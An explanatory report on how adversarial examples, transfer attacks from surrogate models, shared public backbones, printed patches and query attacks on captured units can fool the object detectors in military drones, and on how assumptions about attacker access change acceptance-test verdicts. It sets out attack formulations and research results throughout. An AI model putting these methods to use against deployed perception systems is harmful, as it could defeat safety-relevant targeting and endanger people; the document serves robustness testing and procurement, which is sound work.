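# Model secrecy, captured weapons and transfer attacks in the acceptance testing of military AI

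## What does a fielded military model contain, and what can an attacker know about it?

A buyer uses an acceptance test to decide whether to take delivery of a system or field it. Armed forces test engines and radios this way, and they now also buy drones, munitions and ground vehicles that carry neural networks. A neural network is a program whose architecture (the plan of layers and connections) and weights (a large set of learned numbers) determine its output for any input. Many military models are detectors, which find and label objects in an image, such as vehicles seen from a drone.

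Suppose a defence ministry must accept or reject a drone with such a detector. The vendor has tested it only against attackers who cannot see inside the model (black-box access) and proposes that the ministry do the same. The vendor argues that because the weights are secret, a test that gives them to the attacker would measure a danger that does not exist. The alternative is a test under white-box access, in which the attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute how each change of input changes the output. The same drone can pass one test and fail the other, even with the same targets. Which test better represents a real attack depends on what the drone carries and how close the enemy can get to it.

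### From a camera frame to a steering command

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study drawing on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes guidance modules used in Ukraine that are about the size of a bar of soap. Each contains a small computer with its software, and sometimes a camera. The modules fit many kinds of airframe.

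The camera delivers a grid of pixel values, perhaps thirty times a second. The onboard computer rescales the grid and passes it through the network's layers, which turn it into a list of candidate boxes. Each box has a class ("tank", "truck") and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. If a box classed as a tank remains, a tracker matches it to the nearest similar box in the next frame so that the drone keeps following the same object. The software uses the box's offset from the centre of the picture as a steering error. If the tank is to the left, the flight controller turns the drone left, and the process repeats on the next frame.

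Products divide this work in different ways. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot picks out a truck in a zoomed view and flips a switch. One algorithm tracks the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, a human operator makes the final decision on what to engage, but a drone that has locked on can continue after it loses the operator's signal. Once the signal is lost, nobody can correct the model's mistakes.

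To do all this, the device has to store:

- the weights, and the architecture that says how to use them;
- the class list, which gives the output numbers their names (one Ukrainian product, ZIR, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks);
- the code that prepares the image, applies the threshold, tracks and steers;
- on drones that navigate without satellites, maps.

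The maps can be substantial. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes cameras that compare roads, rivers and terrain with preloaded high-resolution satellite imagery. The training images can stay with the developer, because the finished model runs without them.

A commercial image service can keep its model on a guarded server and send out only answers, but most strike drones have to carry theirs because the radio link can fail. CSIS reports that Russian units place jammers around valuable equipment that block radio within roughly 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also cut the signal, so the link is most likely to fail during the final approach, when the drone needs the detector. Running the model on board is practical because it can be small. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here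 Yet* notes that models for narrow, predictable tasks can run without much processing power, memory or cloud data. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt the software, which CSIS says slows down an enemy who could copy the hardware in weeks. But the encrypted weights are still on board, so an enemy who recovers the drone may recover them too.

### Adversarial examples, in pixels and in paint

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard formulation, the attacker starts with an image x whose correct answer is y, and looks for a change δ that solves

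maximise L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, θ is its weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer. The budget ε limits the size of the change to the image, for instance how much any one pixel may shift. The developer trains the model by adjusting θ to reduce L on fixed images, whereas the attacker changes the image to increase L and leaves θ fixed.

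The usual way to solve the problem is to compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two well-known versions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and returns the image to within the budget after each one. Both methods need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the weights because the calculation runs backwards through every layer.

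Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, gives a sense of how cheap this is. Working from an exact copy of a common image classifier, Lohn altered a photograph of a university building that the model had labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. The altered picture looked the same to a person, and the model was 99.9% sure that it showed a triceratops. None of the versions of the attack took more than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second. (Lohn chose the wrong answer in advance; to do that, an attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising it for the true one.)

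An enemy on a battlefield can rarely edit the pixels a model receives. Doing so would require access to the data passing between the camera and the model, and Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that an intruder with that much access to a military network could do more destructive things. The enemy can instead change the scene by painting a vehicle, fixing a printed patch to its roof or putting objects beside it. These physical changes face different limits from pixel edits. They can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but they have to fit on the vehicle, survive printing, and work from whatever distances and angles the drone views them. To allow for this variation, attackers maximise the average loss over many simulated views of the same patch, a technique called expectation over transformation.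 Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers in one respect, because the patch has to defeat many candidate boxes at several scales, whereas a classifier gives only one answer.

A test on digitally altered images cannot replace a test on altered objects, even when the attacker knows everything about the model. Zhang and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors. The patches cut detection almost to zero when inserted digitally into images. The team then printed them, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The printed patches still confused the detectors at low altitude, but not above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. That height is not a general limit, because the team tested only one vehicle, against detectors that mostly had not learned desert scenes.

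### Four levels of access

NIST classifies attackers by their knowledge as white-box, black-box or, in between, grey-box. For weapons, the black-box category is too broad because it covers both an enemy who has never seen the drone and one who has a working drone on a test bench. Four levels of attacker knowledge separate the cases that matter.

**No access.** The attacker knows, or guesses, that a detector is looking. RAND's scenario fits this level: a force wants to hide a valuable vehicle, knows that its opponent uses AI to sift sensor data, and can alter only the vehicle and its surroundings. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists this as physical environment access. Such an attacker can use camouflage, decoys or a transfer attack, which means designing a pattern on a surrogate (a model the attacker owns) and using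 it against the unseen target model. Transfer can work because models trained for the same task often learn similar boundaries between classes. CSIS reports that the makers of ZIR trained its model on open-source data, which an enemy can also collect to train a surrogate. The attacker cannot check whether any of these methods works on the target model before the drone arrives.

**Outputs observed from afar.** Some drones broadcast their video. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Russian intercept of a Ukrainian drone's video feed that revealed how its terminal guidance engages a target. Such a feed can contain the model's input, or a degraded copy of it, and part of its output. An eavesdropper can see which vehicles drew a lock and which decoys failed, and can pick surrogate models that make the same mistakes. With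 enough recordings, the eavesdropper could train an imitation of the model. According to Lohn, a few hundred or a few thousand observations can suffice for some models, but those figures come from attackers with clean data, while an eavesdropper gets only what the pilot happens to film.

An attacker with **device access** has a working captured unit and can run it, but cannot read the weights. The attacker can still use query attacks, which are refined by sending inputs to the model and observing its outputs. If the unit displays confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from small changes in them. If it displays only lock or no lock, the attacker can locate the boundary between the two by trial and error. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, according to NIST. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes in 1,000 frames in 33 seconds,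 so the time needed is unlikely to protect a captured drone, although a physical patch that has to work from many angles would need far more trials. Unlike an online service, a captured unit has no operator who might notice an unusual run of queries. MITRE adds that an adversary may verify an attack once and then use it against many devices that run copies of the same model, which is a serious concern for mass-produced weapons.

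An enemy who captures a weapon may still be unable to use it. The Ukrainian VGI-9 system requires a PIN before each mission, and CSIS reports that captors without the code cannot use its targeting. The news outlet RBC-Ukraine reports that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module is locked to Ukrainian systems and cannot work on Russian drones even after capture. These locks are meant to stop an enemy from flying the weapon. Querying the model requires less access, because an attacker only needs to show the module images and observe how it responds.

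An attacker with **white-box access** has the model's weights, either read out of memory or stolen from the developer, and can compute gradients directly. Lohn compares the exact model copy used in the triceratops example to a crashed spy drone that an enemy recovers and uses to design camouflage against others of its type. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue calls this level of access "full AI model access" and defines it as complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the class ontology (the list of classes). According to ATLAS, the attacker can then prepare and verify attacks offline, where the owner will hardly notice, and examples optimised in this way are the most effective against the target. The July 2026 version grades the technique "Demonstrated", one step below the "Realized" grade it gives to querying a model through its normal interface. MITRE's companion catalogue for defenders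 repeats the definition from *Full AI Model Access* but does not yet link it to any of the files or components through which a defender would look up countermeasures.

Definitions of a white-box attacker differ in a way that could matter in a contract. NIST's white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model, so an enemy who extracts the weights from a drone that doesn't contain the training data counts only as grey-box. The gradient calculation does not need the training data. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that no enemy will have white-box knowledge in NIST's sense, even though the enemy could still run every attack described above.

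### How the assumed attacker changes the verdict

An acceptance test compares a measured score with a pass mark to reach a decision. In an invented example, the ministry requires the detector to find 70% of vehicles while someone is trying to hide them. The detector finds 82% when the attacker has no access to the model and 40% when the attacker has the weights. The ministry would accept the drone under the vendor's assumption of no access, but reject the same drone if it assumed the attacker had the weights. The choice of assumption changes the decision only when the pass mark falls between the two scores.

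RAND's own experiment is of the latter kind. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to sort everyday pictures into ten classes, and it was 73% accurate. They then attacked it by altering pixels in the pictures, as five attackers with different levels of knowledge. None of the five attackers queried the network.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither architecture nor training data | 18% |
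| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| The weights themselves | 8% |

Secrecy raised the model's accuracy under attack by ten percentage points, from 8% to 18%, while random guessing would score about 10%. Any sensible pass mark would be above 18%, so the ministry would reject this model whatever it believed about the enemy. The team tested one simple network against one basic attack, warned that results vary from case to case, and urged the US Department of Defense to repeat the exercise on the models it uses.

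The verdict also depends on what the test counts. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if a patch hid a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find it once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to keep tracking it. This calculation assumes that the detections are evenly spaced. A patch that works from one direction might hide the vehicle throughout a drone's final approach and fail only after the drone has flown past. In that case, a per-frame score would overstate the detector's performance.

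Testers who are given the weights must also use them well for a test to be severe. NIST describes past defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. In one exercise, researchers got past 13 defences by tailoring their attacks to each one.

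## How can an attack built on one model fool another that the attacker has never seen?

An attacker who has never captured the drone can still prepare a transfer attack. The attacker downloads a public detector or trains one on aerial photographs, designs a pattern that makes this surrogate model miss tanks, and paints the pattern on a real tank. The attacker never uses the drone's own model, so the attack works only if both models make the same mistake. They may not, since the drone's developer probably chose a different architecture, collected different pictures and started training from different random numbers.

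### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were the first to report that mistakes carry over in this way, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained three small networks, A, B and C. Each misread about 2% of a separate set of test digits. They then altered the test digits by roughly the smallest amount that made A misread all of them, and tested B and C on the altered images. Finally, they enlarged the same alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

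| Network shown the digits altered to fool A | Errors, smallest alteration | Errors, enlarged alteration |
|---|---|---|
| B: different layers, same training images as A | 26.2% | 98% |
| C: same layers as A, different training images | 5.9% | 43% |
| B and C, shown random noise of similar strength instead | 2.4–2.6% | 2.7–2.8% |

Random noise had almost no effect, so the alterations must have exploited something that the networks had in common. Larger alterations also transferred much better. The smallest alteration that fools A moves the image just past A's boundary between two digits, so it fails against B if B's boundary lies slightly further on. Someone painting a tank can use the larger alterations.

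These attackers had a large set of labelled images like the target's own. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did without one by using the target's outputs as labels. They sent a handful of images to the target and trained a surrogate on the labels that came back. They then made new images by shifting each one in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, and sent these to the target for labelling. After several rounds, the surrogate's boundaries lay close to the target's. The surrogate's choice of layers made relatively little difference. When the team tried the method on a commercial service whose workings they could not see, it misclassified 84% of the images they had altered to fool the surrogate. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the attack to other kinds of model, such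 as decision trees, and needed only 800 queries.

### A linear example

A model simple enough to work through by hand shows what determines whether an attack transfers. Suppose the target computes a score s = w·x + b from an image x and classifies the image as a tank when s is positive. The weight vector w has length 1, so the score is the image's signed distance from the decision boundary. One image of a tank scores 0.5, and the attacker may move the image by a distance of 1 in any direction.

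An attacker who has the weights moves the image in the direction opposite to w, which lowers the score as fast as possible. An attacker without them moves it opposite to the surrogate's weight vector instead, and the score falls by the distance moved times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Direction the attacker uses | Cosine with the target's | Fall in score | Final score | Result |
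|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own weights | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | Tank missed |
| Surrogate 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Tank found |
| Surrogate 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | Tank missed |
| Random, in a 784-pixel image | about 0.04 | about 0.04 | about 0.46 | Tank found |

The attack succeeds when the cosine exceeds the margin divided by the budget, here 0.5/1. Doubling the budget halves the required cosine, so surrogate 1 would then succeed as well. This fits the digit experiment, where larger alterations raised transfer sharply. Random noise, in the last row, is so weak because a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is almost at right angles to any given one.

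Real networks are not linear, but Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed that the same relation holds approximately for small changes. If ε is the budget (measured as ordinary distance) and θ the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, then

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

A white-box attacker has cos θ = 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that a transfer attacker gets. The length of the gradient depends only on the target, so a model whose output changes steeply with its input is vulnerable whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The approximation gets worse as the alteration grows, and painting a vehicle is a large alteration.

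Suppose the vendor tests the drone's detector against attacks built on surrogate 1, and the detector passes. The enemy happens to train surrogate 2, and an attack built on it makes the same detector miss the tank, even though the detector's weights are still secret. The vendor's result was correct for surrogate 1 and this detector, but it sets no upper limit on how well attacks built on another surrogate could work.

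Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) measured the size of this effect in *RobustBlack*. One target was Swin-L, an image classifier hardened by adversarial training, which means including adversarial examples in the training data. A transfer attack called GHOST fooled it on 0.53% of images when the surrogate was an ordinary network, and on 8.16% when the surrogate was also hardened. A standard set of attacks with full access to the weights succeeded on about 26% of images. A vendor who hardened a detector and tested it only with ordinary surrogates could therefore report near-perfect security in good faith. Always testing with hardened surrogates would not solve the problem, because against an ordinary target GHOST succeeded on 49% of images with the ordinary surrogate but only 18% with the hardened one.

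A buyer who has the weights can measure how well a surrogate matches the target. Demontis and colleagues note that computing the cosine takes little time and requires no simulated attack. A black-box attacker cannot measure it. But a buyer who has the weights could also run the white-box attack instead.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

The cosine predicts transfer but doesn't explain why two independently trained models should have similar gradients. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an early answer, arguing that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way. If so, two networks that separate the same classes will tend to resemble the same linear model, and a change to the input that increases one network's error will also increase the other's.

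Demontis and colleagues tested fairly directly whether attacks transfer better between models with similar gradients. They trained target models, ranging from linear classifiers to neural networks, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s using 5,900 images. They then trained surrogates on a different 5,900 images without querying the targets. When the cosine between two models' gradients was higher, their adversarial alterations were more similar and transfer attacks between them came closer to the white-box result. Both relationships were statistically significant, and the team confirmed its main findings on software that detects malicious Android apps. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data transferred about as well as those trained on all of it. Simpler surrogates generally transferred better than complex ones, because their loss depends less on the chance features of a particular training set.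 An enemy may therefore do well with a simple model and a small collection of pictures.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker alters the image within the budget. A useful but fragile (non-robust) feature might be a faint texture that people never notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns fragile features along with robust ones. Because these features are in the images rather than in any one network, two developers who photograph the same kinds of vehicle will tend to train models that rely on the same fragile features.

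In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels. It scored 63.3% when they had chosen the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule that always turned one class into the same other class. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The network could have learned this only from the tiny alterations, so they must have contained real information about the classes.

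To connect this with transfer, the team used a network called ResNet-50 to make a relabelled set of this kind, then trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from the set were also those that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This correlation covers only five architectures and cannot exclude other causes. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge a counterexample to the broader theory. The researcher Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit fragile features. Those examples do not transfer, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful. That fits the account of transfer, but it also means that some weaknesses belong to one model alone. Secrecy does protect those, so the vendor is partly right.

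Attacks also seem to transfer better between models that share a design, at least for detectors. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) attacked four versions of DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, and tried the altered images on the other versions and on Faster R-CNN, an older design. Each transfer score is the target's loss of precision divided by the loss of the model the attack was built on, so 100% means equal damage to both. On a general collection of photographs, one multi-step attack built on the smallest DETR scored 106–109% on the other three versions and 55% on Faster R-CNN. On driving scenes, for which the team had retrained all the detectors on the same pictures, the figures were 93–99% and 78%. The paper describes transfer to Faster R-CNN as limited, but an attack that keeps half to three-quarters of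 its effect on a different design could still change the result of an acceptance test. The team altered pixels and did not test painted objects.

In the digit experiment, by contrast, sharing training images helped the attacker more than sharing layers did. This is a concern for ZIR because its training data is open-source. Djilani and colleagues point out that experiments behind the main theories of transfer mostly used simple attacks, large alterations and undefended models. The mechanisms are plausible and have support, but this evidence does not establish how much transfer they produce against a well-hardened detector.

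### Ensembles and varied inputs

An attacker who does not know which surrogate resembles the target can use several at once, adding up their losses and looking for one alteration that raises the total. In the linear example this amounts to averaging the surrogates' directions. Suppose that four surrogates each have a cosine of only 0.3 with the target, and that the remaining parts of their directions are at right angles to one another. The average keeps what the surrogates have in common with the target, while the unrelated parts partly cancel. For k surrogates with cosine c, the average has a cosine of

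c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/k)

which for c = 0.3 and k = 4 is 0.53. Any one of the four would fail against the tank image, but together they lower its score by 0.53 and succeed. Three would not have been enough. Real surrogates gain less than this, because models with similar designs or training data also share quirks that the target lacks, and averaging does not remove those. Diversity within the ensemble therefore matters as much as its size.

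In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that attacks could easily make an unseen model give some wrong answer, but almost never transferred when they aimed at one particular wrong answer. They introduced ensembles to solve this problem, and a large proportion of these aimed attacks then transferred for the first time. Even so, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that only 18% of them carried over to the commercial classifier that Liu and colleagues attacked. The difference is roughly that between hiding a tank from a detector and making the detector report it as a civilian car, and an attacker without access to the model should find hiding the tank much easier.

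Ensembles also help when the surrogates were trained on different kinds of images from the target model. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) describes attacks built on networks trained on everyday photographs and used against models that recognise bird species, aircraft types and the like. Replacing one surrogate with four improved transfer significantly. Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, note that transfer attacks still depend heavily on the surrogate and often need ensembles that take a lot of computation to be reliable. A state that wants to hide its armour can presumably pay for the extra computing.

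Varying the input achieves the same thing with less computation. At each step the attacker resizes or shifts the image, or mixes in parts of other images, before computing the gradient. This removes alterations that work only at one exact position or scale, which probably exploit a peculiarity of the surrogate. Expectation over transformation, the technique for making printed patches work, already does something similar. Another family of methods varies the surrogate instead of the image. GHOST changes some of the connections inside one network, which gives the attacker many slightly different surrogates without having to train each one.

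### A public backbone under a secret model

Most developers of image models start with a backbone, a network that someone else has trained on an enormous collection of pictures. The backbone converts an image into a list of numbers describing its content. The developer adds layers that turn this description into an answer, then fine-tunes the result by continuing the training on pictures of the actual task. Many backbones are free to download, so even when the finished model is secret, most of its weights may have started out in a public file.

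An attacker who has the same backbone does not need to know what the added layers do. The attacker can look for an alteration δ that makes the backbone B describe the altered image as differently as possible from the original:

maximise 1 − cos( B(x + δ), B(x) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the lower layers' description of a tank no longer resembles their usual description of one, the layers above receive the wrong information, whatever their weights. The attack needs no labels, no queries and no pictures from the developer's training set.

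In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested transfer attacks on 352 classifiers they had fine-tuned from 21 public backbones, comparing about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target. Attacking the backbone alone worked better than almost all attacks through fine-tuned surrogates, and often came close to the white-box result. In a further test with a single backbone, an attacker who had only its public weights did about as well as one who knew every detail of the target's training but had no weights.

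Two features of the study limit what a buyer can conclude. The study reports that its attack beats a strong query attack, but it allowed the query attack only ten queries per image, far below the thousand or more that such methods commonly use. The results also depended on how much of the model the developer had fine-tuned. Attacks through surrogates worked very well where the developer had trained only the added layers, but lost much of their effect where the developer had retrained all the weights. They were also weaker on specialised pictures, namely pet breeds and flower species. A detector thoroughly retrained on aerial images of vehicles would probably be a harder target than the average model in this study, though the study tested only classifiers, not detectors.

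Other researchers now treat the public backbone itself as a threat. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) assumes an attacker who has the pretrained model but knows nothing about the fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes a similar attacker and seeks to fine-tune a backbone so that attacks built on the public version stop working. A vendor who invokes secrecy should therefore tell the ministry which backbone the model started from and how much of it the developer retrained. If the tester's surrogates don't include that backbone, the test omits what may be the best surrogate available to the enemy.

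### Transfer attacks and query attacks

A query attack needs no surrogate, but it does require access to a working copy of the target model, because the attacker improves the alteration by testing it on the target. The Square attack, for example, changes randomly placed squares in the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It can find weaknesses that no other model shares. In the *RobustBlack* experiments, it fooled the hardened Swin-L on 8.65% of images, whereas transfer attacks with ordinary surrogates fooled it on about 1% or less.

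An attacker can prepare a transfer attack before the weapon enters service, but cannot test it on the weapon's own model. Arakelyan and colleagues cite research by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen model. Even if attacks succeed 30% of the time on average, a tank crew cannot tell whether its own pattern will work. Capturing one drone would remove much of that uncertainty. The attacker could prepare fifty patterns on surrogate models, test them all on the drone, and paint only the one that worked best.

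Some existing attacks combine the two methods. Papernot's team queried the target to build a surrogate, then used the surrogate to craft attacks that transferred to the target. A newer method, BASES, starts with an ensemble of surrogates and uses the target's answers to adjust the weight of each one. Djilani and colleagues found that BASES also depends on which surrogates it uses. Its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when they added hardened surrogates.

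## How often do transfer attacks succeed, on images and in the physical world?

In the experiments described so far, transfer attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 98% of the time. The rate also depends on whether the attack is an altered image file or a printed object in front of a camera. Most researchers work with image files, which they can alter by the thousand. Few have tested printed objects viewed from the air, and even fewer have done so against a model whose internals they could not inspect.

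### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 deepfake detectors and attacked each one with images altered to fool the others. A deepfake detector is a classifier that decides whether a picture of a face is genuine or manipulated. The 60 models covered every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated training images. Pairing each model as a surrogate with the other 59 as targets gives 3,540 ordered pairs.

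For each surrogate, the team used two attacks to alter 2,000 manipulated images so that the surrogate would accept them as genuine. No pixel could change by more than 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. AutoAttack is a standard set of methods for measuring robustness. CW-EOT uses expectation over transformation, as designers of printed patches do, with small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. An attack succeeded if the target accepted a manipulated image that it had correctly flagged before the alteration.

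AutoAttack and CW-EOT both succeeded on more than 99.7% of images against the surrogate itself. Against a different model, AutoAttack's success rate averaged 7.21% and CW-EOT's averaged 19.52%. Taken alone, these averages favour the vendor, because without the target model's weights both attacks failed more than 80% of the time on average.

But the averages combine very different pairs of models. To find out what made attacks transfer more often, the team compared pairs that shared a given feature against pairs that did not, holding the other features fixed.

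| Feature shared by surrogate and target | Gain in AutoAttack's success (percentage points) | Gain in CW-EOT's success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Manipulated training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight gains were statistically significant. An attacker who cannot match the target's architecture can still do well with CW-EOT by matching the target's pretraining. If the developer fine-tuned a public backbone, an attacker can easily match both the architecture and the pretraining.

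The averages also don't show how the successes are spread across images. If an attacker has 20 surrogates and each fools the target on a different 5% of images, the average success rate is 5%, yet some surrogate works for every image. Mamede and colleagues measured this by taking, for each image, whichever alteration did best against the target. With all 59 other models available as surrogates, the mean success rate was 96.37%. After they removed every surrogate that had the target's architecture or had trained on all of its manipulated images, the rate was still 64.48%, and CW-EOT alone accounted for 62.59%.

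They conclude that keeping a model and its training data secret does not establish that the model is robust to black-box attack. The evidence supports that conclusion, but 64% is not the rate an enemy should expect. The team calls the figure an upper bound because picking the best alteration for each image requires seeing how the target responds. An enemy would need a captured drone to see those responses. Even then, the enemy would have to paint a single pattern on each vehicle and rely on it in every frame, while the calculation allowed a new alteration for every image. However, each alteration came from a single surrogate, so the study leaves out the ensembles that a well-funded attacker would use. The realistic rate for an enemy without access probably lies between the averages and the upper bound.

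Deepfake detectors are an imperfect stand-in for military ones. Both usually start from public pretrained networks and learn a narrow task from specialised pictures. But someone who uploads a deepfake controls every pixel of the file, while an enemy facing a drone controls only the scene. The deepfake models also assign one label to a close-up of a face, whereas a drone's detector has to find small vehicles in a wide view. None of the 60 models had defences against adversarial examples, and many were mediocre. On a mixed test set, they rated a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine picture 75.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Such weak models are presumably easier to push into an error. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an attack on a drone would work. The effect of shared pretraining is more likely to carry over, because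 it matches the results of the earlier experiments on public backbones.

### Measuring the damage to an object detector

A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, but a detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there or put the box in the wrong place. Researchers usually combine these errors in a score called mean average precision. They count a box as correct if it overlaps a real object of the same class closely enough. They then lower the confidence threshold step by step, each time measuring precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision averages that over the classes. Many researchers, including Nazeri and colleagues, also average over several overlap thresholds.

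Their driving-scene results show that the same attack can affect two detectors differently. The attack used ten-step projected gradient descent and was developed on the smallest DETR model, then tested on Faster R-CNN, the older design. The last figure for Faster R-CNN in the table is calculated from its clean score and the published transfer rate of 77.6%.

| Detector | Precision on clean images | Precision under attack | Share of precision lost |
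|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, whose weights the attacker used | 37.8% | 4.4% | 88% |
| Faster R-CNN, whose weights the attacker did not use | 55.3% | about 29% | about 47% |

If the pass mark were 25%, DETR would fail and Faster R-CNN would pass, but the two detectors were not tested in the same way. The paper reports no attack built on Faster R-CNN's own weights, so the 29% could mean that the model is more robust or only that the attack suited it poorly. A buyer with only a black-box test score faces the same uncertainty.

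Transfer rates can also mislead because they express damage to the target as a share of damage to the source model. Nazeri and colleagues report that the one-step fast gradient sign method transferred best to Faster R-CNN, and they suggest that a single step relies less on details peculiar to DETR. On the driving scenes, its transfer rate from the smallest DETR was 84.1%, higher than the ten-step attack's. But it had damaged DETR less, and by the same calculation it left Faster R-CNN with a precision of about 37%, so the ten-step attack did more harm. A ministry should ask for the target's score under attack as well as the transfer rate.

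It should also ask for the detection rate at the confidence threshold the drone will use, because mean average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds. A detector could keep a respectable average while its confidence in tanks fell just below the drone's threshold, and the software would then discard those detections.

### Defended models

Transfer attacks succeed much less often against classifiers hardened by adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, letting each pixel shift by up to 4/255 of its range. All but two of the attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images, but none reached 17% against a hardened ResNet-50. In a separate comparison, the success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a model with a defence published in 2020.

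Their figures can also be used to compare attackers with different levels of access. The three hardened models below range from a small classifier to a very large one with more elaborate training, while the surrogates were ordinary models.

| Attacker | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates only, best of ten transfer attacks | 2.3% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Queries to the target (Square) | 20.6% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
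| The target's weights (AutoAttack) | 50.5% | 43.8% | 26.0% |

This is the best evidence for the vendor's position. An attacker with the weights of the hardened ResNet-50 fooled it on nearly half of the images, and one with only surrogates on about one in 34. On RAND's undefended network, secrecy made too little difference to change the verdict. With a hardened model, the buyer's assumption about the enemy can decide the verdict. The table also shows how much of the protection an enemy could remove with a captured unit, without ever reading the weights. (The Square attack edits pixels directly, so an enemy would have to feed images into the unit.)

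Switching to hardened surrogates raised the success rate against hardened targets by 6.4 percentage points, averaged across attacks and targets. Most attacks would still fall well below the white-box rate.

Of the nine hardened models, those with better white-box scores against AutoAttack generally also resisted the black-box attacks better, although the strongest few differed little from one another. One exception was a model that combined a hardened network with an ordinary one. It ranked second on a public leaderboard of white-box robustness, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models ranked far below it. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network shared weaknesses with ordinary surrogates. A buyer who wants to compare products may therefore need transfer tests even if the white-box test decides acceptance.

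None of this shows that a hardened drone can withstand a painted tank. Adversarial training prepares a model for the kind of change used in training, which here was tiny shifts spread over the whole image. A patch can change a small area by any amount.

### Why an average does not predict the next attack

Katzir and Elovici found that nobody can reliably predict whether a given adversarial example will fool an unseen model, so an average success rate is of limited use to either side. In the deepfake study, AutoAttack averaged 2–3% success when surrogate and target had different pretraining, while CW-EOT reached 37% between models that had both trained on all the kinds of manipulation. Even knowing how two models were related was not enough to predict the rate. The full training set contained each of the four specialised sets, but CW-EOT transferred at only 13–14% between models trained on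 everything and models trained on face editing, against 24–34% for the other three specialities.

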